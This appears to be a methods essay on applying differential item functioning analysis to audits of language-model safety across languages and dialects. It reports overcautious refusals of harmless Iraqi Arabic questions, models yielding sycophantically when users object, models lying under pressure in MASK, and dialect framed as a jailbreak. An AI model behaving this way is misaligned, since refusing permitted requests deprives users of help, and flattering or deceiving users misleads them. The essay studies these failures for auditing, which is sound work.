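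Shah and colleagues attribute the increase to a collapse of safety training, but a loss of comprehension could produce much of it. A model that understood neither reply, and had no other reason to prefer one, would choose the agreeing reply half the time. Most of the rates move towards 50%, but several models exceed 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, so random choice can't be the whole explanation. The agreeing replies may have an advantage because they repeat more of the user's words. In an example about tax evasion, the agreeing reply reuses the user's phrases about theft and smart people. A control with two replies that both disagree with the user, only one of which repeats the user's words, would show how much repetition affects the choice.

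The increase was about the same for every type of topic. For Mistral 7B, it was 29 points on both safety-critical and neutral topics. In the IRT model, this looks like an overall language effect (γ) with little extra shift for any type of topic. Individual prompts could still have large shifts in opposite directions that cancel within a topic.

Two bilingual annotators per language checked the translations and gave the same rating 90% of the time. That figure measures agreement between the annotators, not the share of translations that were good.

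### Yielding because of not knowing

Neither of these studies measures the model's knowledge. An invented example shows why that matters. A model answers the same 100 factual questions in English and Swahili, and the user objects after each answer. The model initially gets 80 right in English and 50 in Swahili, and those 50 are among the 80. In both languages, it changes 10% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

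Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Swahili, getting 80 right in English and 50 in Swahili, and a user then disputes every answer. In English, the model changes 8 correct and 12 wrong answers, or 20% of the total. In Swahili, it changes 5 correct and 30 wrong answers, or 35%. The model seems much more sycophantic in Swahili, but the only difference is that it knew fewer answers. In both languages, it changes 10% of the answers it first got right.

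That comparison works here because the model is equally likely to change any correct answer. Usually, a model is less likely to change correct answers to easy questions. Suppose the model still changes 60% of its wrong answers, but now changes 4% of its answers to the 50 questions it gets right in both languages and 20% of its English answers to the 30 it gets right only in English.

| Questions counted | Equally firm: English | Equally firm: Swahili | Firmer on easy questions: English | Firmer on easy questions: Swahili |
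|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 20% | 35% | 20% | 32% |
| First correct in that language | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| First correct in both languages | 10% | 10% | 4% | 4% |

Here the usual correction makes the model look less sycophantic in Swahili, because only the easiest questions remain in the Swahili set. Using only the questions the model got right in both languages removes this bias, but the result then applies only to those easier questions, which differ from model to model.

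The rate to report depends on how it will be used. A hospital choosing a chatbot for Swahili speakers should use the rate across all questions, because a patient who talks the chatbot into a wrong answer is misled whatever the reason. A developer deciding whether to teach the model more facts or train it to withstand pressure needs separate rates for known and unknown answers.

### Real data on knowledge and yielding

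In October 2026, Pokharel and Agrawal distinguished "true sycophancy", where a model changes a correct answer after the user objects, from "uninformed deference", where it changes a wrong one. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, with 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and Global MMLU. After the first answer, the user objected in one of four ways, such as saying that most people disagree.

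On TruthfulQA, Llama changed a wrong answer in 41% of trials and a correct one in 23%, so it mostly yielded when it didn't know the answer. GPT-5.4 mini changed wrong and correct answers about equally often, in 15% and 17% of trials. Between 40 and 45% of the changed wrong answers became right, so counting every change as sycophancy would penalise models for many corrections.

Qwen had the largest differences between languages. It changed 64% of its correct TruthfulQA answers in English but only 10% in Japanese. These rates come from different sets of questions, because it first got 70 right in English and 60 in Japanese, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If success in the two languages were unrelated, the sets would share about 42 questions. On those, Qwen would have changed at least 40% of its English answers, even if it changed its answers to all 28 other English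 questions, and at most 15% of its Japanese answers.

Selection could matter more for the paper's general finding that models often yield more in languages where they are more accurate. The invented example produces this pattern without any difference in firmness, because higher accuracy in a language adds harder questions to the set. In Pokharel and Agrawal's more elaborate statistical analysis, the link was clear in only one of six combinations of model and test.

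Lucky guesses have the opposite effect. Llama got 63% of the four-choice Global MMLU questions right in English and 44% in Japanese. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, about 20% of its correct answers in English were lucky, and about 42% in Japanese. A model is likely to abandon a guess more easily when challenged, so it may seem more sycophantic in the language where it is less accurate, even if the test includes only questions it first answered correctly.

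Asking each question several times in fresh sessions would expose most guesses. An analyst could then extend the logistic regression for DIF with a measure of knowledge:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂G + b₃K + b₄(K × G)

As before, P is the chance that a model keeps a correct answer to one question, T is how often it keeps its correct answers to the others in that language, and G is the language. K is the share of, say, ten neutral tries in that language on which the model gets this question right. For a model that always knows the answer (K = 1), the DIF is b₂ + b₄. The sign of b₄ shows whether knowing the answer helps a model keep it more or less in Swahili. With only one try, K would contain so much chance error that models with the same K could still differ in what they know, which is the problem that SIBTEST corrects for in total scores.

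### Lying under pressure

There appears to be no multilingual version of MASK and no other test that compares lying under pressure across languages. Translating MASK's 1,000 public examples would not be enough to make scores comparable, because its honesty score also depends on how much the model knows. MASK counts an example as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict, and divides the number of lies by all the examples. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 90% of the examples in English and lies on 40% of those, a lie rate of 36%. In Swahili, it has a consistent belief on 60% and lies on half of those, a lie rate of 30%. The model would appear more honest in Swahili, even though it lies more often there when it has a consistent belief.

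A DIF analysis would therefore use only examples on which a model has a stable belief in both languages, and would establish that belief separately in each. Judging Swahili statements against English beliefs would count ordinary ignorance as lying. The analysis would then match models on how often they lie in that language and look for examples that draw lies more or less often than the overall rate predicts. One likely cause is a difference in the pressure to lie, since a threat or a plea may sound weaker in translation.

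The grading would need checking in every language. People who graded 150 of the English examples by hand agreed with the automatic result 86% of the time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared MASK's labels with those of a model that read the whole conversation and found low agreement. That model often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest, and when the researchers checked by hand, they frequently agreed with the model. They consider this less serious when MASK is used only to compare how often different models lie. It would be serious for a comparison of languages if the labels missed more lies in one language than in another.

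## Can DIF methods be used for dialects?

DIF methods can compare dialects of one language without any change to the mathematics. In the equation of Zhang and colleagues, for example, Egyptian Arabic could be the focal group and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, the reference group. The main difficulty is changing the dialect of a prompt without changing anything else. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied DIF methods to safety behaviour by dialect.

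### What changes when the groups are dialects

A prompt can be more or less in dialect. A speaker of African American English (AAE) may use one of its features in a sentence and leave out another. Speakers of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, mix in words from other local languages. Spelling varies too. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of Singlish, reproduces online comments with many abbreviated or respelled words. Iraqi Arabic has no standard spelling, so *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, uses its own conventions. A model might refuse one spelling and answer another, so a test needs several spellings of at least some prompts.

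Dialect also gives a model information about the speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models texts in AAE and in standard American English and asked about the writers. Some pairs had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and no text mentioned race. The models linked AAE with adjectives more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in experiments with people. They also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs, and chose the death penalty more often in a hypothetical murder case when the defendant's statement was in AAE. The models described African Americans much more positively when asked about them directly.

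The newest model in that study was GPT-4, and the study did not measure refusals. But its results are good reason to expect that a dialect prompt changes both the wording and what the model infers about the speaker.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that texts with more AAE features evoked stronger stereotypes. A logistic regression DIF test can account for this by setting the group variable G to the number of dialect features in the prompt, instead of 0 or 1. "He doesn't have a camera" has none, while "He don't have no camera" has two, the uninflected verb and the double negative. The coefficient b₂ then measures the shift per feature. Mantel–Haenszel can't do this in its usual form, because it compares two separate groups.

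In one respect dialects are easier to compare than languages, because strong models usually understand both versions. Alseelawi and Aljumaily report that most of their 27 models scored 14 to 18 points lower on the Iraqi track than on the standard one, but the Iraqi track includes an extra task, extracting details from official letters, on which every model did badly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 on the letters and 84.4 on the Iraqi track as a whole, so it must have averaged nearly 100 on the Iraqi comprehension and knowledge questions, as it did in standard Arabic. When a model understands both versions that well, poor comprehension is an unlikely cause of a prompt shift.

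### Three ways to make matched prompts

The first option is a program that applies grammatical rules, such as VALUE, which converts standard English into AAE. It applies the same rules to every sentence, but Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* that its output is often incoherent and hard to understand. The rules also change some prompts more than others. A long request with a negative and several verbs gets more dialect features than a short command, so it could show DIF just because of its grammar. If DIF increases with the number of changes, the analyst should compare prompts to which the program made the same number of changes.

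A language model can do the rewriting instead. Zhou and colleagues gave a model 11 grammatical features of AAE, with examples, and had it convert exam questions into AAE. AAE speakers preferred the model's sentences to those of an earlier model-based converter 74 to 79% of the time. To check for lost information, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo turn 100 converted questions back into standard English. Two people and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the originals, and on average they found no difference in meaning in 93.7% of the pairs.

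That figure is probably too favourable, because a model can repair an error when it converts the text back. In one of the paper's questions, about remote procedure calls in computing, the converter turned "cannot call procedures" into "can't holler at procedures", and GPT-4 Turbo turned that back into "cannot invoke procedures". The last version is fine, but the models in the study had to answer the one with "holler". Even an error rate of 6.3% would affect about 20 prompts in a test the size of MultiJail, and each could show DIF.

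Harmful prompts add another problem because the rewriting model may refuse to rewrite them. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite 8,270 harmful prompts from Modern Standard Arabic into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. It detected 157 refusals and resolved all but two by trying again or switching to a second model. Dropping the refused prompts would have made the test milder, but keeping them means that a different model may have written the dialect versions of some of the most harmful requests. Effects of that model's style could then be mistaken for effects of the harm. A rewriting model might also soften requests it accepts.

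Prompts are most natural when speakers write their own, but then the content changes along with the dialect. Native speakers approved every question in *Mizan*, and none is a translation. The 265 Iraqi questions therefore have no counterparts among the 75 standard ones, which rules out a DIF analysis. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by translating AAE texts into standard English. Any awkwardness from the translation then appears in the standard version. A test with half of its prompts originally written in each variety could estimate the effect of rewriting, as with translations between languages.

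### Accuracy is not refusal

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on their converted questions. GPT-4's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85.3% in standard English to 71.1% in AAE. If the conversion spoiled 6.3% of the questions, that would explain at most 6.3 points of the 14.2-point drop, though the true share of spoiled questions may be higher. When prompted in AAE, the models also gave simpler explanations with different kinds of words, and were less consistent when asked the same question again. These results show differences in quality of service, but they don't measure refusal, jailbreak resistance or honesty.

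In a comparison closer to safety, Zhou and colleagues gave the AAE questions to the usual version of Llama 3.1 8B and to an "uncensored" version without its safeguards. Accuracy hardly changed (47.8% and 47.3%), but the text became simpler, with the readability score rising from 57.3 to 63.6. They suggest that safeguards restrain a model's tendency to adapt its style to dialect. But they report this comparison only for AAE prompts, and the uncensored version may write more plainly in response to every dialect. The experiment also can't show whether removing the safeguards changes refusals more in one dialect than in the other.

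### Refusals and the speaker's stated identity

Most research on who gets refused has varied what users say about themselves. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, and 3.6% of the time without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase. The questions stayed in standard English, so the increase in Claude's refusals is an effect of stated identity, not dialect.

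Later studies also found large effects of identity, though not always in the same direction. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), some models never refused a harmless task when the prompt gave them a Black persona, while others refused up to 40% of the time. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that models refused requests for jokes roughly 16 percentage points less often when the speaker was blind.

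In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested both dialect and stated identity. They asked Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity in standard English, and others gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish without stating an identity. Qwen never refused. The table shows how many of Gemma's replies were evasive.

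| Instruction | Stated identity | Evasive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | None | 95 |
| AAE | None | 116 |
| Singlish | None | 16 |
| Standard English | Black | 630 |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that nearly eliminates refusals, but the table doesn't support this for AAE. The drop from 630 to 116 comes from removing the stated identity. Among prompts without a stated identity, AAE drew slightly more evasions than standard English, a difference that could easily be chance. Singlish drew far fewer evasions than standard English.

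These replies may also have little to do with safety. The prompts were unfinished sentences, and about 98% of the replies the study counts as refusals were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Such a request may only mean that the model could not interpret the incomplete sentence.

The format of a test can affect refusal rates more than the dialect does. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of African American English prompts and 39% of standard English ones when they were presented one at a time. When both versions were presented together, it refused 11% of each.

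### Refusals of harmless Iraqi Arabic

Alseelawi and Aljumaily found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven harmless questions about everyday Iraqi words, such as "khosh" (good), on each of three runs. Anthropic's interface labelled the refusals as cybersecurity violations. The model refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 models refused nothing in either variety.

The refusals are real, but the evidence that dialect caused them is weaker than it looks. Six of the seven were on the 50 Iraqi comprehension questions, and the standard track had only 20 comprehension questions. If the six refusals were spread at random over these 70 questions, all six would be on Iraqi questions about 12% of the time. The two sets also contain different questions. A much better test would be to keep the question the same but ask what the standard Arabic word for "good" means.

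### Harmful requests in five Arabic dialects

*SalamahBench* comes closest to a DIF analysis, because every harmful prompt exists in all six varieties. Abdelnasser and colleagues gave the prompts to four models and averaged each model's unsafe rates over 11 types of harm. The average for Karnak, an Arabic model, rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to 25.4% in the dialects. Fanar's average rose from 11.4% to 12.9%, and ALLaM's showed no clear change. The average for Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model, rose from 1.3% to between 3.4% and 5.9%, depending on the dialect.

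The results depend heavily on the judge model. In a sample of 1,440 replies that people had labelled, the main judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 89% of the unsafe ones, while another, PolyGuard, flagged 7%. PolyGuard rated Karnak the safest of the three Arabic models, and Qwen3Guard rated it the least safe. Comparing dialects does have an advantage over comparing languages here, because the judge was given nearly the same kind of text in every condition. People identified 98.5% of the replies in the sample as standard Arabic, although the prompts came equally from all six varieties.

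Abdelnasser and colleagues look for types of harm that depart from a model's general trend by subtracting the model's average change from its change for each type. This resembles DIF, but they don't match models on a trait, and they subtract percentages. The table shows three types of harm for Karnak in Lebanese Arabic, and its last column repeats the subtraction in logits.

| Type of harm | Unsafe, standard | Unsafe, Lebanese | Change beyond average (points) | Change beyond average (logits) |
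|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 42.9% | 59.3% | +11.4 | +0.37 |
| Privacy | 7.7% | 16.0% | +3.3 | +0.53 |
| Hate | 7.2% | 7.8% | −4.4 | −0.21 |

The shift for weapons stands out when measured in percentage points, while the shift for privacy looks ordinary. Privacy has the larger shift in logits because its unsafe rate more than doubled from a low level.

Requests that infringe copyright and other intellectual property are the best candidate for DIF. Qwen's unsafe rate on them rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%, and ALLaM's also rose in every dialect, but Karnak's hardly changed. Faulty rewrites of the prompts could be responsible, since native speakers have checked only 120 prompts, all of them Egyptian. Four models are too few to match on θ, but running several dozen more on the same prompts would provide enough data for a DIF analysis.

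### A design that separates dialect, identity and setting

To tell the effects apart, a test has to vary them independently. An analyst would write each request in standard and dialect wording, with and without a stated identity, and in two cultural settings. That makes eight versions of each request. For one harmless request, the logistic regression could be

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃S + b₄C + b₅(D × S)

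P is the chance that a model refuses the request, and T is how often the model refuses the other harmless requests in the same version. D is 1 for dialect wording, S is 1 if the user states an identity, and C is 1 for the local setting. As before, a general effect of dialect would appear in T, so the other coefficients describe only this request.

The term D × S shows whether dialect has its effect by revealing who the speaker is. Suppose that, when the user states no identity, models with the same T refuse the request 5% of the time in standard English and 20% of the time in AAE. Suppose they also refuse it 20% of the time when the user writes in standard English but says that they are Black. If dialect matters only because it reveals the speaker's race, stating the race in AAE adds nothing, so the rate stays at 20%. If wording and identity have separate effects that add up in logits, the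 rate rises to 54%. Haq and Saldías didn't test AAE with a stated identity.

Two of the factors need an extra version as a control. Stating any identity may change a model's replies, so some prompts should name a different group. An informal version in standard English, with slang and typing errors but no dialect grammar, would separate the effects of dialect from those of register. Hofmann and colleagues used noisy texts and Appalachian English for a similar purpose, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard text could adequately explain their results. With both controls, each request has 18 versions. Detecting small shifts would also take many more models than these studies used.

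The cultural setting is the hardest factor to vary, because it can change the right answer. *Lost in Localization* (2025), a safety test for Singapore, labels requests for illegal help according to Singapore law. Asking how to import chewing gum for sale is harmless in London but is a request for help breaking the law in Singapore. A model would be right to refuse only in the Singapore setting, whether the user wrote in Singlish or standard English. The analyst should therefore use requests that deserve the same response in both settings, and have local reviewers confirm this before testing any model.

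## What should an auditor do with a flagged prompt?

An auditor should find out why a flagged prompt gives different results across languages or dialects before changing anything, and keep the prompt if it and the grading are sound. School test makers are more inclined to drop flagged questions, because a question that is harder for one group for an irrelevant reason harms those test-takers by lowering their marks, and dropping it ends the harm.

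Deleting a sound prompt from a safety audit would hide, but not remove, the danger to people who use the model in Swahili and anyone their requests could hurt. A mistranslated prompt still needs correcting.

### How a total can hide a local failure

Take a test of 100 harmful prompts, to each of which a model responds safely 90% of the time in English. In Swahili, 90 of them work the same way, but the other ten, all about weapons, are 1.0 logit harder. A 90% chance equals ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 logits, so the ten prompts fall to 1.20 logits, or a 77% chance of a safe response. The overall unsafe rate in Swahili is then

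(90 × 10% + 10 × 23.2%) / 100 = 11.3%

The model gives unsafe replies about weapons more than twice as often in Swahili as in English, but its overall rate of unsafe replies rises by only 1.3 percentage points, from 10.0% to 11.3%.

With ten replies per prompt in each language, the difference between the totals has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. On the weapons prompts alone, the difference is 13 points with a standard error of about 5, which is significant (p = 0.01). That test is valid only if the auditor decided in advance to examine weapons, because picking the ten worst of 100 prompts would produce a gap even if language made no difference.

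A limit on the total can miss much worse failures on individual requests. An audit that allows a two-point rise would pass a model that always refuses two of 100 requests in English but always answers them in Swahili, if nothing else changed. In a test the size of MultiJail, one such reversal adds only 0.3 points.

### Expert review in human testing

Makers of translated exams rely on people as well as statistics. The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contains 18 guidelines, of which only five concern developing the test. Three cover preconditions, four cover confirmation (gathering evidence that the versions are comparable), and two each cover administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation. Translating a safety benchmark and running it is only part of that work.

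The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks national experts to review the questions in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. For the 2022 round, 68 national centres rated how relevant each mathematics question was to pupils' "preparedness for life" and whether its content was in their curriculum. On average, they rated 81% of the questions highly relevant and 2% not relevant. According to the OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?*, experts' earlier comments had led to changes in the questions and marking guides, many of which eased cultural concerns. Safety auditors could similarly ask local reviewers, before testing any model, whether a request would be harmful where they live and whether a model should refuse it.

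Experts can also help explain DIF after it has been found statistically. *Cross-Cultural Differential Item Functioning in the PISA 2022 Creative Thinking Assessment* combines an IRT-based method with a qualitative diagnosis of the tasks, and suggests that such studies should draw more on cultural experts and the teams that design the items.

### Partial invariance

Test makers can keep an item that clearly works differently in one language by giving it separate values for that language, instead of deleting it or assuming that it works the same way everywhere. Under this approach, called partial invariance, most items have the same difficulty and discrimination in every group, and these common items put the groups on the same scale. In the example, 90 prompts would have the same values in English and Swahili, while each weapons prompt would have a Swahili difficulty 1.0 logit above its English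 one.

The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how PISA does this for each combination of country and language. Analysts first fit one set of values for all groups. For each question and group, they then compare the observed chance of a correct answer with the chance that the common values predict. They measure the gap with the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared gap across the group's range of ability. If a question's RMSD for a group exceeds a threshold, they give the question separate values for that group, and they lower the threshold in steps to 0.12. They do this only if the group has given at least 250 answers to the question, and groups that depart in a similar way share the new values where possible.

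The OECD prefers to keep the answers to a flagged question rather than drop them, because they still help to estimate ability within the group. But the question no longer counts towards the set that is comparable across groups.

In the example, the weapons prompts would barely qualify for their own values. If every model had a 90% chance of a safe response in English, the gap would be 0.13, slightly above PISA's threshold.

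But PISA's treatment of the largest gaps would be dangerous in a safety audit. When the RMSD exceeds 0.4, analysts drop the question for that group. If the common values predict a 95% refusal rate for a request, but models refuse it only 50% of the time in Swahili, the request would exceed this limit. The mistranslated hot-wiring prompt in Bengali probably would too. PISA's rule would remove both, although the Swahili result could be the most important finding of the audit.

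The table shows how three treatments of the ten weapons prompts affect the results. The overall level is the language model's estimated trait in Swahili minus its estimated trait in English, under the 1PL model.

| Treatment | Unsafe rate in Swahili | Overall level in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Keep, with the English values | 11.3% | −0.14 logits |
| Delete | 10.0% | 0 |
| Keep, with separate Swahili values | 11.3% | 0 |

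Separate values give the most accurate account, because the model's resistance is unchanged on the other 90 prompts. But someone who reads only the overall level would conclude that the model is equally safe in both languages, just as if the auditor had deleted the ten prompts. This matters less in PISA, where the main purpose is to compare average ability and the difficulty of one question in one country is of little interest. A safety auditor should publish the separate values alongside the overall level.

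Partial invariance also requires enough common items. In PISA mathematics, more than 85% of questions kept the international values in 115 of 125 groups. In reading, 34 of Viet Nam's 87 questions (39%) needed their own values, and the OECD could not establish a strong link between Viet Nam's results and the international scale.

Translated benchmarks may be closer to Viet Nam's case. Dhar and colleagues flagged about 36% of their mathematics questions for DIF, counting the anchors as free of it. The comparison is rough because they used a significance test rather than PISA's measure of misfit. Some questions were also much more stable than others. Across the eleven languages, the standard deviation of a question's difficulty rank ranged from 3 places to 92, out of 250. This supports giving separate values to individual items rather than only correcting for the language as a whole. If too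 few prompts work alike across languages, the auditor should report the Swahili results on their own and make no claim about a difference in overall level.

### A rule for each cause

| What the review finds | What to do | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changed the request | Retranslate it and rerun all the models | Use the new replies |
| The judge misgraded replies | Correct the grading method and rescore both languages | Use the new grades |
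| A reply is garbled or off topic | Put it in a separate category | Neither safe nor unsafe |
| The prompt is sound and draws harmful help | Keep it and report a safety failure | Unsafe |
| The right response differs between countries | Treat it as a local prompt | Report it outside the comparison |
| Nobody finds a cause | Keep it and mark it as unexplained | As graded |

The auditor should set these rules before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer who dislikes a result can look for a reason to discard the prompt, and almost any translation has something to criticise. Reviewers should therefore get flagged and unflagged prompts mixed together, without knowing which are which.

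The auditor also has to correct shifts in both directions. Suppose translation errors make ten of the 100 prompts 1.0 logit harder to answer safely in Swahili and another ten 1.0 logit easier, and the model is otherwise equally safe in both languages. The Swahili unsafe rate is then 10.7%. If the auditor repairs only the ten harder prompts, the rate falls to 9.4%, and the model appears safer in Swahili than in English. Repairing all twenty gives the correct rate of 10.0%, the same as in English.

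If a mistranslated prompt is harmful in its own right, the auditor can keep it as an extra Swahili prompt with no English counterpart and use the corrected version in the comparison.

Garbled replies need their own category because how they are counted can reverse a comparison, as it did for Vicuna in Bengali. If the auditor publishes the counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

When a sound prompt gets harmful help from the model, the developer has to fix the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest using prompts with large shifts for further training. The developer then can't use those prompts to check whether the training worked, because the model may have learned to refuse only those requests. The auditor should hold back other prompts on the same subject, written by different people, for the retest.

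### The audit in order

The auditor first writes down the claim to be tested. For example, the claim might be that a model's unsafe rate at the settings ordinary users get is at most two percentage points higher in Swahili than in English overall, and at most five points higher for any single type of harm. The limit for each type of harm would catch the weapons failure in the example, which the overall limit would miss. The claim also determines which models to test, though estimating DIF for even one model requires replies from several dozen others.

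The auditor next matches the prompts across languages and pairs each with a harmless request that uses similar words. For example, a question about posting anthrax could be paired with one about posting baking powder. If the model refuses both more often in Swahili, it may just be stricter in that language. Native speakers should check every translation. Zhang and colleagues found that 106 of 945 MultiJail translations (11%) were poor, unintelligible or had noticeable problems, even though native translators had produced them. Their instructions are worth copying. They told raters to judge the translation rather than the harm, and to mark down "start a car" as a translation of "hot-wire a car" even if the grammar was correct.

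The auditor then collects the same number of replies in each language, each in a fresh session. Ten per prompt are enough for a first pass over a whole test but too few to judge a single prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 77% on one prompt, the auditor needs about 120 replies in each language. The auditor needs fewer replies overall if they collect ten for every prompt and then 120 new ones for each prompt that looks suspicious.

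The auditor should check the scoring before any DIF analysis. Native speakers grade a sample of replies in the original language, including replies to harmless prompts, and a second judge model grades the same sample. The choice of judge can matter more than the language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge of the same replies, GPT-4o mini's measured unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase more than twice the 1.3 points in the worked example. The auditor should therefore use one fixed version of the judge for all languages.

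Once the grades are reliable, the auditor checks whether groups of prompts, such as fraud, weapons and harmless requests, relate to each other in the same way in both languages. If they don't, a single overall level may mean different things in each language. The auditor then chooses anchor prompts, preferably based on the reviewers' ratings of the prompts rather than on the replies, and prepares at least one alternative set.

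The auditor should run the DIF analysis with two methods, such as logistic regression and an IRT model, and set a minimum effect size in advance. A prompt that both methods flag under each anchor set is a strong candidate for review. A prompt that only one method flags may still deserve attention if the harm would be severe. The auditor should also compare the audited model's own rates on each prompt across languages, because DIF describes the pattern across models. If only the audited model fails on a prompt in Swahili, the average shift across models could be close to zero.

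Native speakers then review the flagged prompts and the replies to them, and the auditor applies the rules in the table. After any correction, the auditor repeats the analysis, because a corrected prompt or new grades also change the scores used to match the models.

### What to publish

The raw unsafe rate in each language should come first, from before any repairs or exclusions. It mixes several causes, but it doesn't depend on the choice of anchors or on an IRT model, and it gives readers a figure against which to check the auditor's decisions. The report should also include:

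- the corrected rates, with the number of safe, unsafe, invalid and missing replies behind each one
- rates for each type of harm, and refusal rates for the harmless counterparts
- the overall level in each language, the anchors used to estimate it, and the results with other anchors
- every flagged prompt's shift with its margin of error, its safe rate in both languages, the cause that reviewers found and the action taken
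- the models, sampling settings, dates, number of replies and exact version of the judge

Publishing the full text of a prompt that reliably draws harmful help in Swahili would give attackers a working method. The auditor can send the text to the developer first and publish a description of the request with its rates of harmful replies. Other qualified auditors should have access to the original prompts and replies so they can check whether the auditor was right to call the prompt sound.
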